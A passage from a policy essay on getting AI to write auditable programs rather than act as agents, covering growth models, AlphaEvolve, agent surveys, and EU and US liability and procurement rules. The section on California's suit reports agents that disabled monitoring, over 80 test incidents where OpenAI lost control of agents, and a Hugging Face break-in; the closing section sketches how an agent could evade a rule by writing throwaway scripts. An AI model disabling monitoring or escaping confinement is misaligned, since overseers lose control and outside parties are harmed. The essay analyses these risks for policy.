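This is a good argument against having an AI advise a clerk on every invoice, but a much weaker one against a program that approves invoices by itself, because nobody has to wait for the clerk. In the tests by Trooskens and colleagues, the general model was far slower than the program.

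Narrow software still relies on people, who are slower, to handle exceptions. Suppose a clerk takes two minutes per invoice, and the program sends the clerk 5% of them. The office then needs an average of six seconds of staff time per invoice, so the same staff can handle at most 20 times as many invoices as before. Giving the exceptions to a general model would remove that limit. If the rules changed frequently, people would also be needed to review each new version of the program.

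Speed is also a risk, even with narrow software. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that was running ordinary trading software, not an AI agent, and whose losses mounted before its staff could work out what had gone wrong. A program that acts without a human needs checking before it starts, because there may be no time to correct it afterwards.

### Learning by acting

The other half of the argument is about intelligence. Gwern reasons that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions, and better wherever acting helps, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

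This reasoning compares how well the two systems could perform, but not what each case costs to process or whether anyone can check the result. Agents can also write programs. An agent with 10,000 similar invoices to process might well write a script and run it, and the agents that Ni and colleagues tested used far fewer tokens once they had such scripts. So even if agents become the usual choice, programs may do much of the work. The strategy would add a requirement that someone check them before they run.

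Acting also lets a system choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find, to within a thousandth of the possible range, the amount above which a bank rejects payments. If it sees only randomly chosen past payments, it will need about 1,000 of them before two fall close enough on either side of the limit. If it can submit test payments, it can try the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half contains the limit, and so on. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For an error of ε, choosing the examples reduces the number needed from roughly 1/ε to roughly log₂(1/ε).

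A system that learns only from records of experts at work also has few examples of what happens after the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. Gwern warns that a tool trained this way may be safe in that it isn't an agent, but fail badly outside routine use. A program that a builder AI wrote from an office's past approvals could have the same weakness.

AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, shows how much acting can help. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that had not come up in human games.

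AlphaGo did this exploring in practice games, though, before anyone relied on it. A builder AI can likewise experiment in a simulator, and the office can then install a program that no longer changes. This part of the argument therefore applies mostly to the builder, and it is another reason confinement makes a builder less useful. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that training AIs on longer and harder tasks makes them more inclined to act on their own initiative, whether or not developers want this. If so, an AI that can complete a large verification project will itself be an agent.

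Tasks that keep changing are a harder problem for the strategy. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, and later switched to reinforcement learning, which adjusts recommendations according to how viewers respond. Fraud detection changes too, and some of the information comes only from acting. If the office blocks every suspicious invoice and never follows up, it won't find out which ones were honest. An agent could let a few through to see what happens. A program could do this too, but somebody would have to decide how many risky invoices the office can afford to pay, and the office should probably make that decision anyway. The agent has an advantage where conditions change faster than people can review new versions of a program.

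### Will separate services merge into an agent?

Drexler expects narrow services to be able to do anything a general agent could, which would leave people little reason to build one. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees that AI services could replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system, but he doubts that this arrangement would last. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

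One of Ngo's reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he revised it as he wrote. He can't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so it may be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a system that picks up new tasks quickly.

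Drexler has replied that distant skills, such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, have few direct links, so keeping them apart loses little. That is plausible, but it doesn't help with the essay. The essay was never a good candidate for this strategy, though, because it has neither stable rules nor a clear measure of success. Approving an invoice, by contrast, depends on a few fields and records, and a program that reads those needs no information about the rest of the business. Ngo's point therefore limits how many tasks the strategy can cover, but it gives little reason to expect failure on the tasks that suit it.

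Another early reader of Drexler's report predicted that developers would tackle the hardest tasks of the day with structured systems of separate parts, then replace these with single trained systems once they had enough data and computing power. By then they would be using structured systems for even harder tasks. Chess partly fits this pattern, since Stockfish now combines a network with ordinary code. The flow-control programs by Garnier and colleagues are a counterexample, because they beat trained networks on most of the tasks.

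Ngo also argues that a collection of services would end up behaving like one agent anyway. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company may then combine the AIs into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

Explicit programs reduce this risk somewhat. Suppose a retailer connects a program that forecasts demand to one that orders stock and one that pays the invoices. Nobody approves the individual decisions, but an auditor can still read each program's rules and the code that connects them. If the retailer instead has a general model decide which programs to run and which new ones to commission, each program is still narrow and readable, but the model is managing the business, and the auditor can't read the rules it follows.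 To get the benefits of the strategy, a developer therefore has to apply it to whatever coordinates the programs as well.

In 2023 another critic pointed out that Drexler's 2019 report had not discussed foundation models, the very large models that developers train once on general data and then adapt cheaply to each task. The report had given him the impression that developers would train a separate system for each task. He illustrated the difference in cost with invented figures. If automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If the general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, ten tasks cost about $1.01 trillion.

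This objection is strong against training narrow networks one at a time but much weaker against writing programs, because the builder AI is itself a foundation model whose cost is already spread over everything it writes. However, foundation models also make direct action very cheap to set up. A program now competes with a page of instructions to an existing model rather than with an expensive, specially trained agent. The same critic still expects specialised systems where there is enough work to justify building them, because a general model costs more to run.

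Drexler replied that general models make specialisation easier, since one model can translate, summarise or write code depending on how people set it up. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that systems with many components have become dominant and that so-called agentic workflows organise work on particular tasks. But he had already conceded in 2023 that language models seemed to make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that someone would probably build them. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* also raises the question of what happens if models become so large that only a few companies can compete, about which Drexler says little. Those companies would strongly influence whether their customers get programs or agents.

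### What RAND's growth model measures

If agents are more capable, an economy that does without them may give up a lot of growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, tries to estimate how much. It compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which AI can do any job by itself and copy itself.

The two worlds differ in what counts as labour. If ω is the number of people whose work one AI agent can do, then

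labour in Tool World = people,

labour in Agent World = people + ω × AI agents.

Research works similarly. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but the number of researchers still depends on the population. In Agent World, AI agents are researchers too, and each produces one to 20 times as many ideas as a person. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, each with different values for ω and the other uncertain quantities.

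| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Growth is thus 3.8 percentage points a year higher on average with agents than with tools, and the median difference is 2.6 points. Sytsma variously describes Agent World's GDP in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times that of Tool World. The figure in his results table is 3.55. Even that is a poor guide to a typical simulation, because in a few of them Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude richer, which pulls up the average. The median growth rates give a much smaller gap over 20 years:

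(1.046 / 1.020)²⁰ ≈ 1.65.

Neither figure measures what the strategy discussed here would give up, because Tool World is much more restrictive. Tool World assumes that software can't do a job by itself. The strategy allows this, as when an invoice program runs without a clerk or a builder AI writes and proves software with little supervision. The amount of work an economy could do would therefore depend less on the number of people in it than in Tool World.

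Agent World is more favourable than anything a developer can count on, because Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe, that they do what people want, and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption. He describes the result as an upper bound. The strategy exists because people doubt the first two assumptions, so a comparison based on them leaves out the strategy's main benefit.

The model may still be useful for comparing versions of the strategy. In its simulations, growth takes off only when AI agents make up nearly all of the research workforce, and the gain is small if they make up less than a quarter. Research is hard to turn into explicit programs because it consists largely of situations nobody has met before. A rule that kept AI from doing research by itself could therefore eliminate most of the modelled gain. A rule that covered only invoices, firewalls and power grids, and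 let confined AI systems continue doing research, might eliminate much less. But it would also leave the most capable AI acting directly in the laboratory.

Sytsma calculates how large Tool World's unmodelled benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be to make up for the lost output. For the years to 2045, they would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. He considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative includes a chance of human extinction. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times a year's GDP. However, a single company would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe, so it has little reason to make this calculation.

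### What developers earn and who pays for mistakes

A company that sells access to a model usually charges by the token, so it earns more when customers call the model for every case. In an example by Trooskens and colleagues, a customer with a million cases a month would pay about $21,500 a month in model fees to have the model handle each case, or a single fee of less than a dollar to have it write a program that handles them. Formal verification uses many more tokens, but it is also largely a one-time sale.

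A developer therefore has little reason to suggest a program to a customer who is happy to pay for an agent. But several companies sell models that write code, and one that made its model worse at this to keep customers from switching to programs would lose business to the others. A program would cut the customer's bill, but the customer has to notice the opportunity and have someone who can specify the task.

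Developers also believe there is demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that users want them and investors are excited about them. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. An agent that can take on a whole job is easier to describe to an investor than a thousand small programs, and the developer can sell it to customers without knowing anything about their tasks.

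Speed to market also favours agents. An office can write instructions for a model in an afternoon and improve them as problems appear, but to write a specification it must settle the difficult questions first. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts worked with Google's AlphaEvolve, which needs a statement of the problem and a simple starting program. The experts spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state and finding scores that led to valid solutions. Their problems were scientific and mathematical, so specifying an invoice policy should take much less time. But that time went into deciding what to ask for, and having AI write the code doesn't shorten that work.

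As Kleppmann pointed out, the losses from bugs often fall on users, and the same is true of an agent's mistakes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. Its developers learn about errors only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients who wait longer for approval. Patients bear some of the harm from a mistake but have no say in how the company built the agent. A company that loses no money when approval is delayed has less reason to pay for a specification that would prevent the delay.

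Competition makes this worse. Suppose one company spends three months specifying and verifying an invoice service, while its rival launches an agent in two weeks. If customers can't tell which service is safer, many will have signed with the rival before the careful company has anything to sell. Countries face the same pressure on a larger scale. In Sytsma's model, getting agents that can multiply on their own a year sooner is worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median simulation, assuming all goes well.

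### Why Google chose a readable rule

Some incentives point the other way, as with a scheduling rule in Google's data centres. Gwern cites a list by Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, which said machine learning could replace rules of thumb anywhere engineers used them to make a decision. Dean's examples included deciding which jobs should share a computer, which items a cache should discard and how a compiler should arrange instructions.

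For the first of these, Google ended up with a rule in ordinary code. Its data centres run on a system called Borg, which assigns each incoming job to a machine. A machine may run out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of memory, or the reverse, and then the leftover capacity is stranded because no job can use it. AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using, tried out changes in a simulation built from past records, and found a better one. For each machine, let

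*c* = processor capacity the job needs / processor capacity free on the machine,

*m* = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine.

The new rule gives the machine a score of

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score.

An engineer can see from the formula why this works. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and they equal 2 only when *c* = *m*, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use equal fractions of the free cores and memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free, so *c* is 0.8, *m* is 0.25 and the score is about −4.6. Borg chooses A. Choosing B would have left that machine with 48 gigabytes free but only one core to use them.

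The engineers tested the rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then installed it throughout Google's data centres. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the rule had been running for more than a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The code performed better than a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, which the engineers had also considered. They also valued that they could understand the code, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a fault in it could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine that was too small.

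Google could make this choice without caring about AI safety. The company owns the computers and pays for its own scheduling mistakes, and it makes so many scheduling decisions that even a 0.7% gain is worth a lot. The task also had a score and a good simulator. Under these conditions, a company's ordinary interests can lead it to choose explicit code. But the alternative here was a network trained for this one task, so the case is weak evidence of how well readable code would compete with general agents.

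By 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve for two more kinds of task on Dean's list. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that in two days the system found better rules for what a cache should discard, which had previously taken people months. The system also suggested new compiler strategies that cut the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. A rule it refined for Google's Spanner database cut the data written, relative to what users had asked to store, by 20%. Learning improved these systems, as Dean expected, but AI did the learning beforehand and left behind code or a strategy that engineers could examine.

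Google now sells this service, which shows that a developer can earn money from building narrow software. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) presented it to business customers in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, and it has been available to all customers since July 2026. In one project that Google Cloud describes, AlphaEvolve wrote a routing algorithm that the logistics company FM Logistic now uses daily at its warehouse in Poland. The new routes are 10.4% more efficient than the company's earlier ones, which were already heavily optimised, and should save more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year.

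The market for such work has limits. Google Cloud says customers must provide a scoring function, which rules out tasks whose success they can't measure. Companies that sell AI-written code will also sell it whether it improves neural networks or replaces them, and many customers use the service to improve them. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. In research on power grids, AlphaEvolve raised the share of problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

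### What companies that use agents report

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people responsible for 86 agents in regular use or in trials. Respondents' main reason for building agents was productivity, which 80% mentioned, while only 12% mentioned reducing risk. Of those who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent.

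That 83% probably overstates how often agents do better than the alternative. The researchers counted only agents in use or on trial, so they would have missed a company that tried an agent and went back to ordinary software. Many respondents had also made no comparison. Still, these companies had working agents and were mostly satisfied with them, so a narrow program would have to offer something more to replace them.

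Lower costs will often not be enough to draw developers to explicit code. The interviewed teams said that running the model cost very little compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. Speed also matters less than one might expect. Two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond because people would have taken much longer, so answering in milliseconds would have added no value. Only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed immediate responses, and they included makers of voice agents, which are poor candidates for explicit code because they have to hold a conversation.

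The best argument for narrow software in this survey is reliability, which was the main difficulty in developing agents. Teams dealt with it by restricting what the agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had laid out the sequence of steps in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Across the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One team's agent could read information about a live system and write bug reports, but couldn't change the system.

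Pan and colleagues conclude that companies deliberately give up some capability for more control. This partly follows the strategy, since the steps run in a fixed order that people can read. The fixed order also lets a company replace one step at a time with a program, beginning with the coverage lookup. But a model still decides what happens within each step, and the reason for the restrictions may not last. The agents used models from 2025, and as models make fewer mistakes, companies will have less reason to restrict them, unless they also worry about rare but serious failures.

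Model updates also cause problems for agents. A team adjusts its instructions and tests to one model's behavior, and a newer model can break them even if it is more capable, so some teams kept old models running beside new ones. An explicit program doesn't change when a developer releases a new model. This stability should remain an advantage for longer than everyday accuracy does, because it doesn't depend on models being bad at the task.

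### Where private incentives stop

A company that pays the running costs and bears most of the consequences of mistakes has good reasons of its own to use explicit programs for frequent, stable tasks. Its engineers also benefit from code they can read, because they have to repair it. Other parts of the strategy mainly benefit people outside the company, so the company has much less reason of its own to adopt them.

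| Part of the strategy | Support from a company's own interests | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Programs for frequent, stable tasks | Strong | They cost less to run and behave predictably |
| Code that the company's engineers can read | Strong | They can find faults faster |
| Access for outside auditors | Weak | Rivals may learn from the code, and the public gets much of the benefit |
| Proofs of properties that protect other people | Weak | The company pays for the proof, and others avoid the losses |
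| Sending exceptions to a person | Weak | A model usually costs much less than a clerk |
| Confining the builder AI | Mixed | A break-in can be very costly, but confinement slows the work every day |

Google chose to publish its scheduling rule, so outsiders can inspect it too. But a bank that found a better way to detect fraud would want to keep it secret from fraudsters and competitors. Showing the code to an auditor in confidence would solve much of that problem, but few companies will pay for an audit that no customer, insurer or regulator has asked for.

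Proofs could help a careful company stand out. Customers usually can't judge a vendor's claim that its software is safe, but they can recheck a proof. The company that spent three months on its invoice service would then have something its rival couldn't easily copy. This works only if customers understand what the specification covers and care about it. An office might pay extra for a proof that the software will never overspend on an order. It is less likely to pay for a proof that the software protects its suppliers' bank details, unless liability law or the terms of a public contract make the office responsible for those suppliers' losses.

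## What regulators and public buyers could do

Governments can give companies a reason to pay for audits and for proofs that mostly protect other people. They can ease the rules for software that outsiders can check, make developers pay for harm, or buy checked software themselves. They could also forbid powerful AI from acting directly. Where existing laws favour AI-written programs, they mostly do so by accident, because lawmakers did not have such programs in mind.

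### Does a program written by AI count as AI?

Regulators could favour explicit programs by placing fewer duties on them. The European Union's AI Act seems to do this already, because it doesn't cover ordinary software. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". If a programmer writes the invoice program by hand from the office's policy, the Act does not apply to it.

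It is less clear whether the Act covers the same program if a builder AI writes it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (29 July 2025), "infers how to" refers to the phase in which developers build the system. Basic data processing falls outside the Act only if it involves no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of the system's life. A builder AI has certainly learned and arguably reasons, so on a strict reading everything it writes is an AI system, even 200 lines of code that only look up records and compare amounts.

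On a more lenient reading, the software falls outside the Act if people chose its rules. If the office's staff approved a specification that settles the decision for every invoice, they defined the rules and the builder AI only implemented them, much as a compiler would. This argument is weaker for a rule the AI found by itself, such as Google's scheduling formula. But even that formula might be outside the Act, because the Commission also excludes some systems that speed up established optimisation methods, such as those for allocating satellite bandwidth.

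| Program | Who chose the rules | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice program written by hand | Staff | Not an AI system |
| Invoice program written by AI to a complete specification | Staff | Arguable |
| Scheduling rule found by AI through trial and error | The AI | Arguably an AI system, unless the optimisation exclusion applies |
| Invoice program with a small network that reads scans | Staff for the decisions, training for the reading | AI system |

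These are only judgements. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word. The lenient reading makes more sense, because under the strict one two identical programs could be regulated differently depending on who wrote them. However, the wording about the building phase favours the strict reading.

On either reading, the Act does not favor software just because it is auditable. An auditor could read both an early medical expert system, built from rules that experts wrote down, and a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with predefined rules. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI because they draw conclusions by logical inference, but it excludes the chess program.

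The invoice office has little to worry about, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under the Act. The question matters for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. Duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses named in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover.

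Until December 2027, a company therefore avoids no high-risk duties by ranking applicants with an explicit program instead of a general model, because those duties do not apply yet. The delay postpones by 16 months any incentive the Act gives companies to use explicit programs. It also gives lawmakers time to clarify how they will treat AI-written code.

A clear exemption would need careful drafting. If it required people to choose the rules, a company could have an employee sign off on thousands of rules that an AI invented. If it required readable code, the company could put a short readable program in front of a model that makes the real decision. Lawmakers could prevent both by exempting only programs that call no model and whose specification an outside auditor has reviewed.

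### When a clinician can review the reasons

American rules for medical software come closer to rewarding auditability. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), by the FDA, which regulates medical devices, explains that a December 2016 law excluded certain software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. One of the conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA issued new guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January.

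The FDA applies the same test to rule-based programs and generative AI, according to Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026). A rule-based program should pass more easily because it can display the exact rule behind a recommendation. For example, if it suggests a lower dose because a patient's kidney function is below a stated limit, the doctor can check both the limit and the test result.

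But a developer can also meet much of what the FDA recommends through documentation. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends stating the intended use, the patients and the required inputs, along with a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A company could write all this about a neural network without being able to explain why the network recommended surgery for a particular patient. The FDA has some defence against this because, according to the National Law Review, it also considers how much time the clinician has and how automated the software is.

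The larger problem for the strategy is that this exemption favors software that only gives advice. A program that sets the dose itself leaves the clinician nothing to review, so it remains a device however readable its code is. That is reasonable for software nobody has examined, but the same rule applies even if the developer had the whole program checked in advance. A rule that suited the strategy would be based on whether an outside auditor can inspect the program before release, since that doesn't require a busy doctor to review every case.

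### How aviation gives credit for proof

Aviation regulators already accept proofs in place of some tests. DO-178C, the software standard for commercial aircraft, requires developers to show evidence that they have met its objectives. Its predecessor, DO-178B, dated from 1992 and relied heavily on testing. According to the slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), developers who used formal methods had to persuade the authority that a proof should count, and they complained about the lack of objective criteria for judging one. A developer could pay for a proof and still have to run all the tests.

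The industry began a revision in 2005 and issued DO-178C in December 2011, with a supplement on formal methods called DO-333. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy et al., 2013) describes how formal verification can now replace some forms of testing. The FAA recognises the supplement in *AC 20-115D* (2017), and EASA does so in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

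Suppose a function must never move a wing flap beyond a set angle. Engineers would normally test it with inputs just below and just above the limit and record the results. Under DO-333 they can instead state the limit formally and prove that the function respects it for every input, but they must then meet some extra objectives. Military Embedded Systems reports that Airbus and Dassault Aviation have shown how to do this with a combination of proofs and reviews. It helps to declare which data each function may depend on. A similar declaration for the invoice program could expose code that copies bank details into a log.

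This is the clearest existing reward for proof, and it works because the proof replaces expensive tests. If the tests for a component cost $50,000 and a proof costs $30,000, the developer saves $20,000 when the regulator accepts the proof instead. If the regulator requires both, the proof adds $30,000 to the bill. As AI makes proofs cheaper, the saving may grow without any change in the rules, unless AI makes testing cheaper just as fast.

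Developers could game a rule that accepts proofs in place of tests by proving something weak and skipping a test that would have caught a real fault, such as the swapped fields in Philipp's SSH program. Regulators should therefore waive a test only when the proof covers the faults that test would catch. Proof is also optional, so a cautious developer may choose familiar tests over a method that brings closer scrutiny. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* calls the supplement a great improvement but says developers were likely to need more guidance, which NASA commissioned from Boeing and Rockwell Collins.

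Other industries can copy this only where they already require expensive evidence that software works. Nobody requires the invoice office to test its software, so a proof wouldn't spare it any required testing.

### Liability for defective software

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm to others, because the company must pay for it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and requires its maker to compensate people injured by a defect. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to update their own laws to comply.

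In the earlier invoice example, an $860 proof removed an expected loss of $2,000. Suppose the same figures apply to a home heating controller whose faults harm its buyers. If victims recover only 30% of such losses, the maker expects to pay $600, which is less than the proof costs, so it will skip the proof. At 60% recovery, the maker expects to pay $1,200, so the proof is cheaper.

The directive should help victims recover more compensation. They still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The maker of an explicit program can try to rebut these presumptions by rerunning the program on the same inputs and showing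 the court its code and proof. A company that sold a general model may have no comparable way to explain what happened.

On the other hand, readable code makes it easier for a victim to find the faulty line. The directive also excuses a maker who proves that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence might succeed for an unreadable network but would be hard to use for 200 lines of readable code. Countries may remove the defence for some products, and they would do well to remove it where a company chose an unreadable system for a task that an explicit program could do.

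Liability also depends on whether a company's product calls a general model or is a program that an AI wrote. A model that the product calls is probably a component, so its developer may be liable too. An AI that only wrote the program is not part of it, so the company selling the program would probably be liable alone. This could make customers prefer agents, though it also gives the model's developer a reason to recommend programs.

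The directive covers only injury to people, including their mental health, and damage to property or data that isn't purely professional, so many losses fall outside it. If the invoice program pays the same bill twice, the office has no claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company can also limit what it pays by selling through a subsidiary with few assets, although it cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

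The directive also would not normally cover a builder AI that breaks into another company during testing, before anyone has sold a product. The Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law on 22 October 2026. One of these members wants the law to cover testing and development. The centre-right replied that the AI Act is enough. Rules that cover testing would fill an important gap for this strategy, because the builder AI does its work before the program reaches a customer.

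### Security duties and insurance

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and the products may process only the data they need. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A small explicit program has an advantage under the Cyber Resilience Act, because it gives attackers fewer ways in and doesn't follow instructions hidden in its inputs. But a manufacturer can comply without a proof. Because the Act refers to "known" vulnerabilities, a company can also game the requirement by not looking for them. A reporting duty limits this. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according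 to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The duty also covers products already on the market, which are otherwise exempt from the Act's requirements until someone substantially modifies them.

Insurers could price all these risks. An insurer that trusted proofs might charge less to cover verified software, a discount even a small company would notice. It would also have to consider how many customers could fail at once. Suppose 1,000 offices each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The expected total is $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, claims will very rarely exceed $20 million. If all the offices use the same software and a fault hits them together, the expected total is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

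General models and widely shared programs both carry this risk. A proof reduces it by ruling out some faults for every customer at once, though a gap in the specification would also affect every customer. Insurers may find it easier to exclude AI-related losses than to learn how to judge specifications. European lawmakers will be slow to find out whether they do, because the Commission's first report on the directive is not due until 9 December 2030. That report must cover the availability of product liability insurance. An insurer that offered a discount would need to check how exceptions are handled, because an office could insure its verified program and quietly let a general model handle every case the program rejects.

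### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can also sue under laws that are not specific to AI. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since.

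The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If each counted as one violation, the penalties would come to about

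80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That is trivial for OpenAI, though a court might count violations differently. The state's other demands matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it wants court orders requiring the company to change its practices.

The suit concerns how a developer confines its AI before release, a part of the strategy that product liability misses, though auditable software earns no credit under it. If California wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to isolate their builder AIs. Less helpfully, a company might also decide to promise less and publish less, because Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring. Publishing less is also risky, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of publicly disclosing only 27 of the incidents.

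### What a public buyer can ask for

A public buyer can often reward auditable software through its contracts, without waiting for a new law. A city that buys an invoice program could demand the specification, the code, the proof and a list of every part the proof doesn't cover, and run the proof checker on its own computer before paying. It could also insist on the right to show everything to an outside auditor. With the specification, the city could later have another supplier build a replacement.

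The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) similarly advises American defence officials to "use automatically verified evidence, when possible, not manually vetted documents". An official has to reread a long safety document after each update, but a computer can recheck a proof every time. The report's committee declined to recommend how to use AI because the technology changes too fast, but it expects this advice to hold whatever happens. The advice is not a purchasing rule, so it rewards suppliers only if officials act on it.

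Officials would first have to know what they want, and the committee notes that many practitioners find formal specifications hard to write. It suggests having AI quickly build a prototype that nobody inspects, using it to work out the requirements, and then building a better system from those. The committee considers it irresponsible to rely on the prototype. A buyer could pay for the two stages separately, but if the prototype seems to work, someone will be tempted to cancel the second stage and keep using the prototype.

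Governments can also pay for verified software before there is a market for it, as ARIA does with its 2026 grants for verified components. Because Ammann's programme makes its tools open source, later buyers won't have to pay for them again. The grants make verified software cheaper to produce, but suppliers still need customers, and governments could become customers through public contracts.

A supplier can game such contracts by proving only what is easy. Bursuc and colleagues found weak specifications even in a benchmark, where nobody was trying to win a contract. So the buyer should get the specification from someone other than the supplier, and hold back part of the payment until an independent team has looked for gaps. A small town can't do this alone, but a national agency could write specifications for common tasks and share them.

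### Forbidding powerful AI to act directly

The most ambitious rule would allow the most powerful AI only to write software. It would be easy to evade if it only required every action to come from a program. An agent could write a ten-line script for each invoice, run it immediately and delete it. Every payment would then come from explicit code, but the AI would still be making each decision.

The rule would therefore need to require that a person or an independent checker approve each program before it acts on a real system, and that each program handle a whole class of cases. Lawmakers would also have to decide which models are powerful enough to need confining and which tools a builder may use. They would need to forbid approved programs from calling such a model, and separately restrict programs that train new ones. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, such as a failing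 power grid that only a general model can diagnose in time, and companies would push to widen that exception.

Within one country, inspectors could check whether a builder AI has passwords for outside systems. Banks and grid operators could also accept commands only from registered programs, identifying each by a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. An unregistered agent then couldn't send payments directly, but it could still use an employee's login or feed false invoices to a registered program.

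EU product law offers a partial model for regulating AI services from abroad. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the Product Liability Directive lets victims claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU, or if there is neither, from the company that handles its deliveries. A government could hold local sellers responsible for foreign AI services in the same way. This would not cover a foreign company that uses agents to run its own factories or do its own research.

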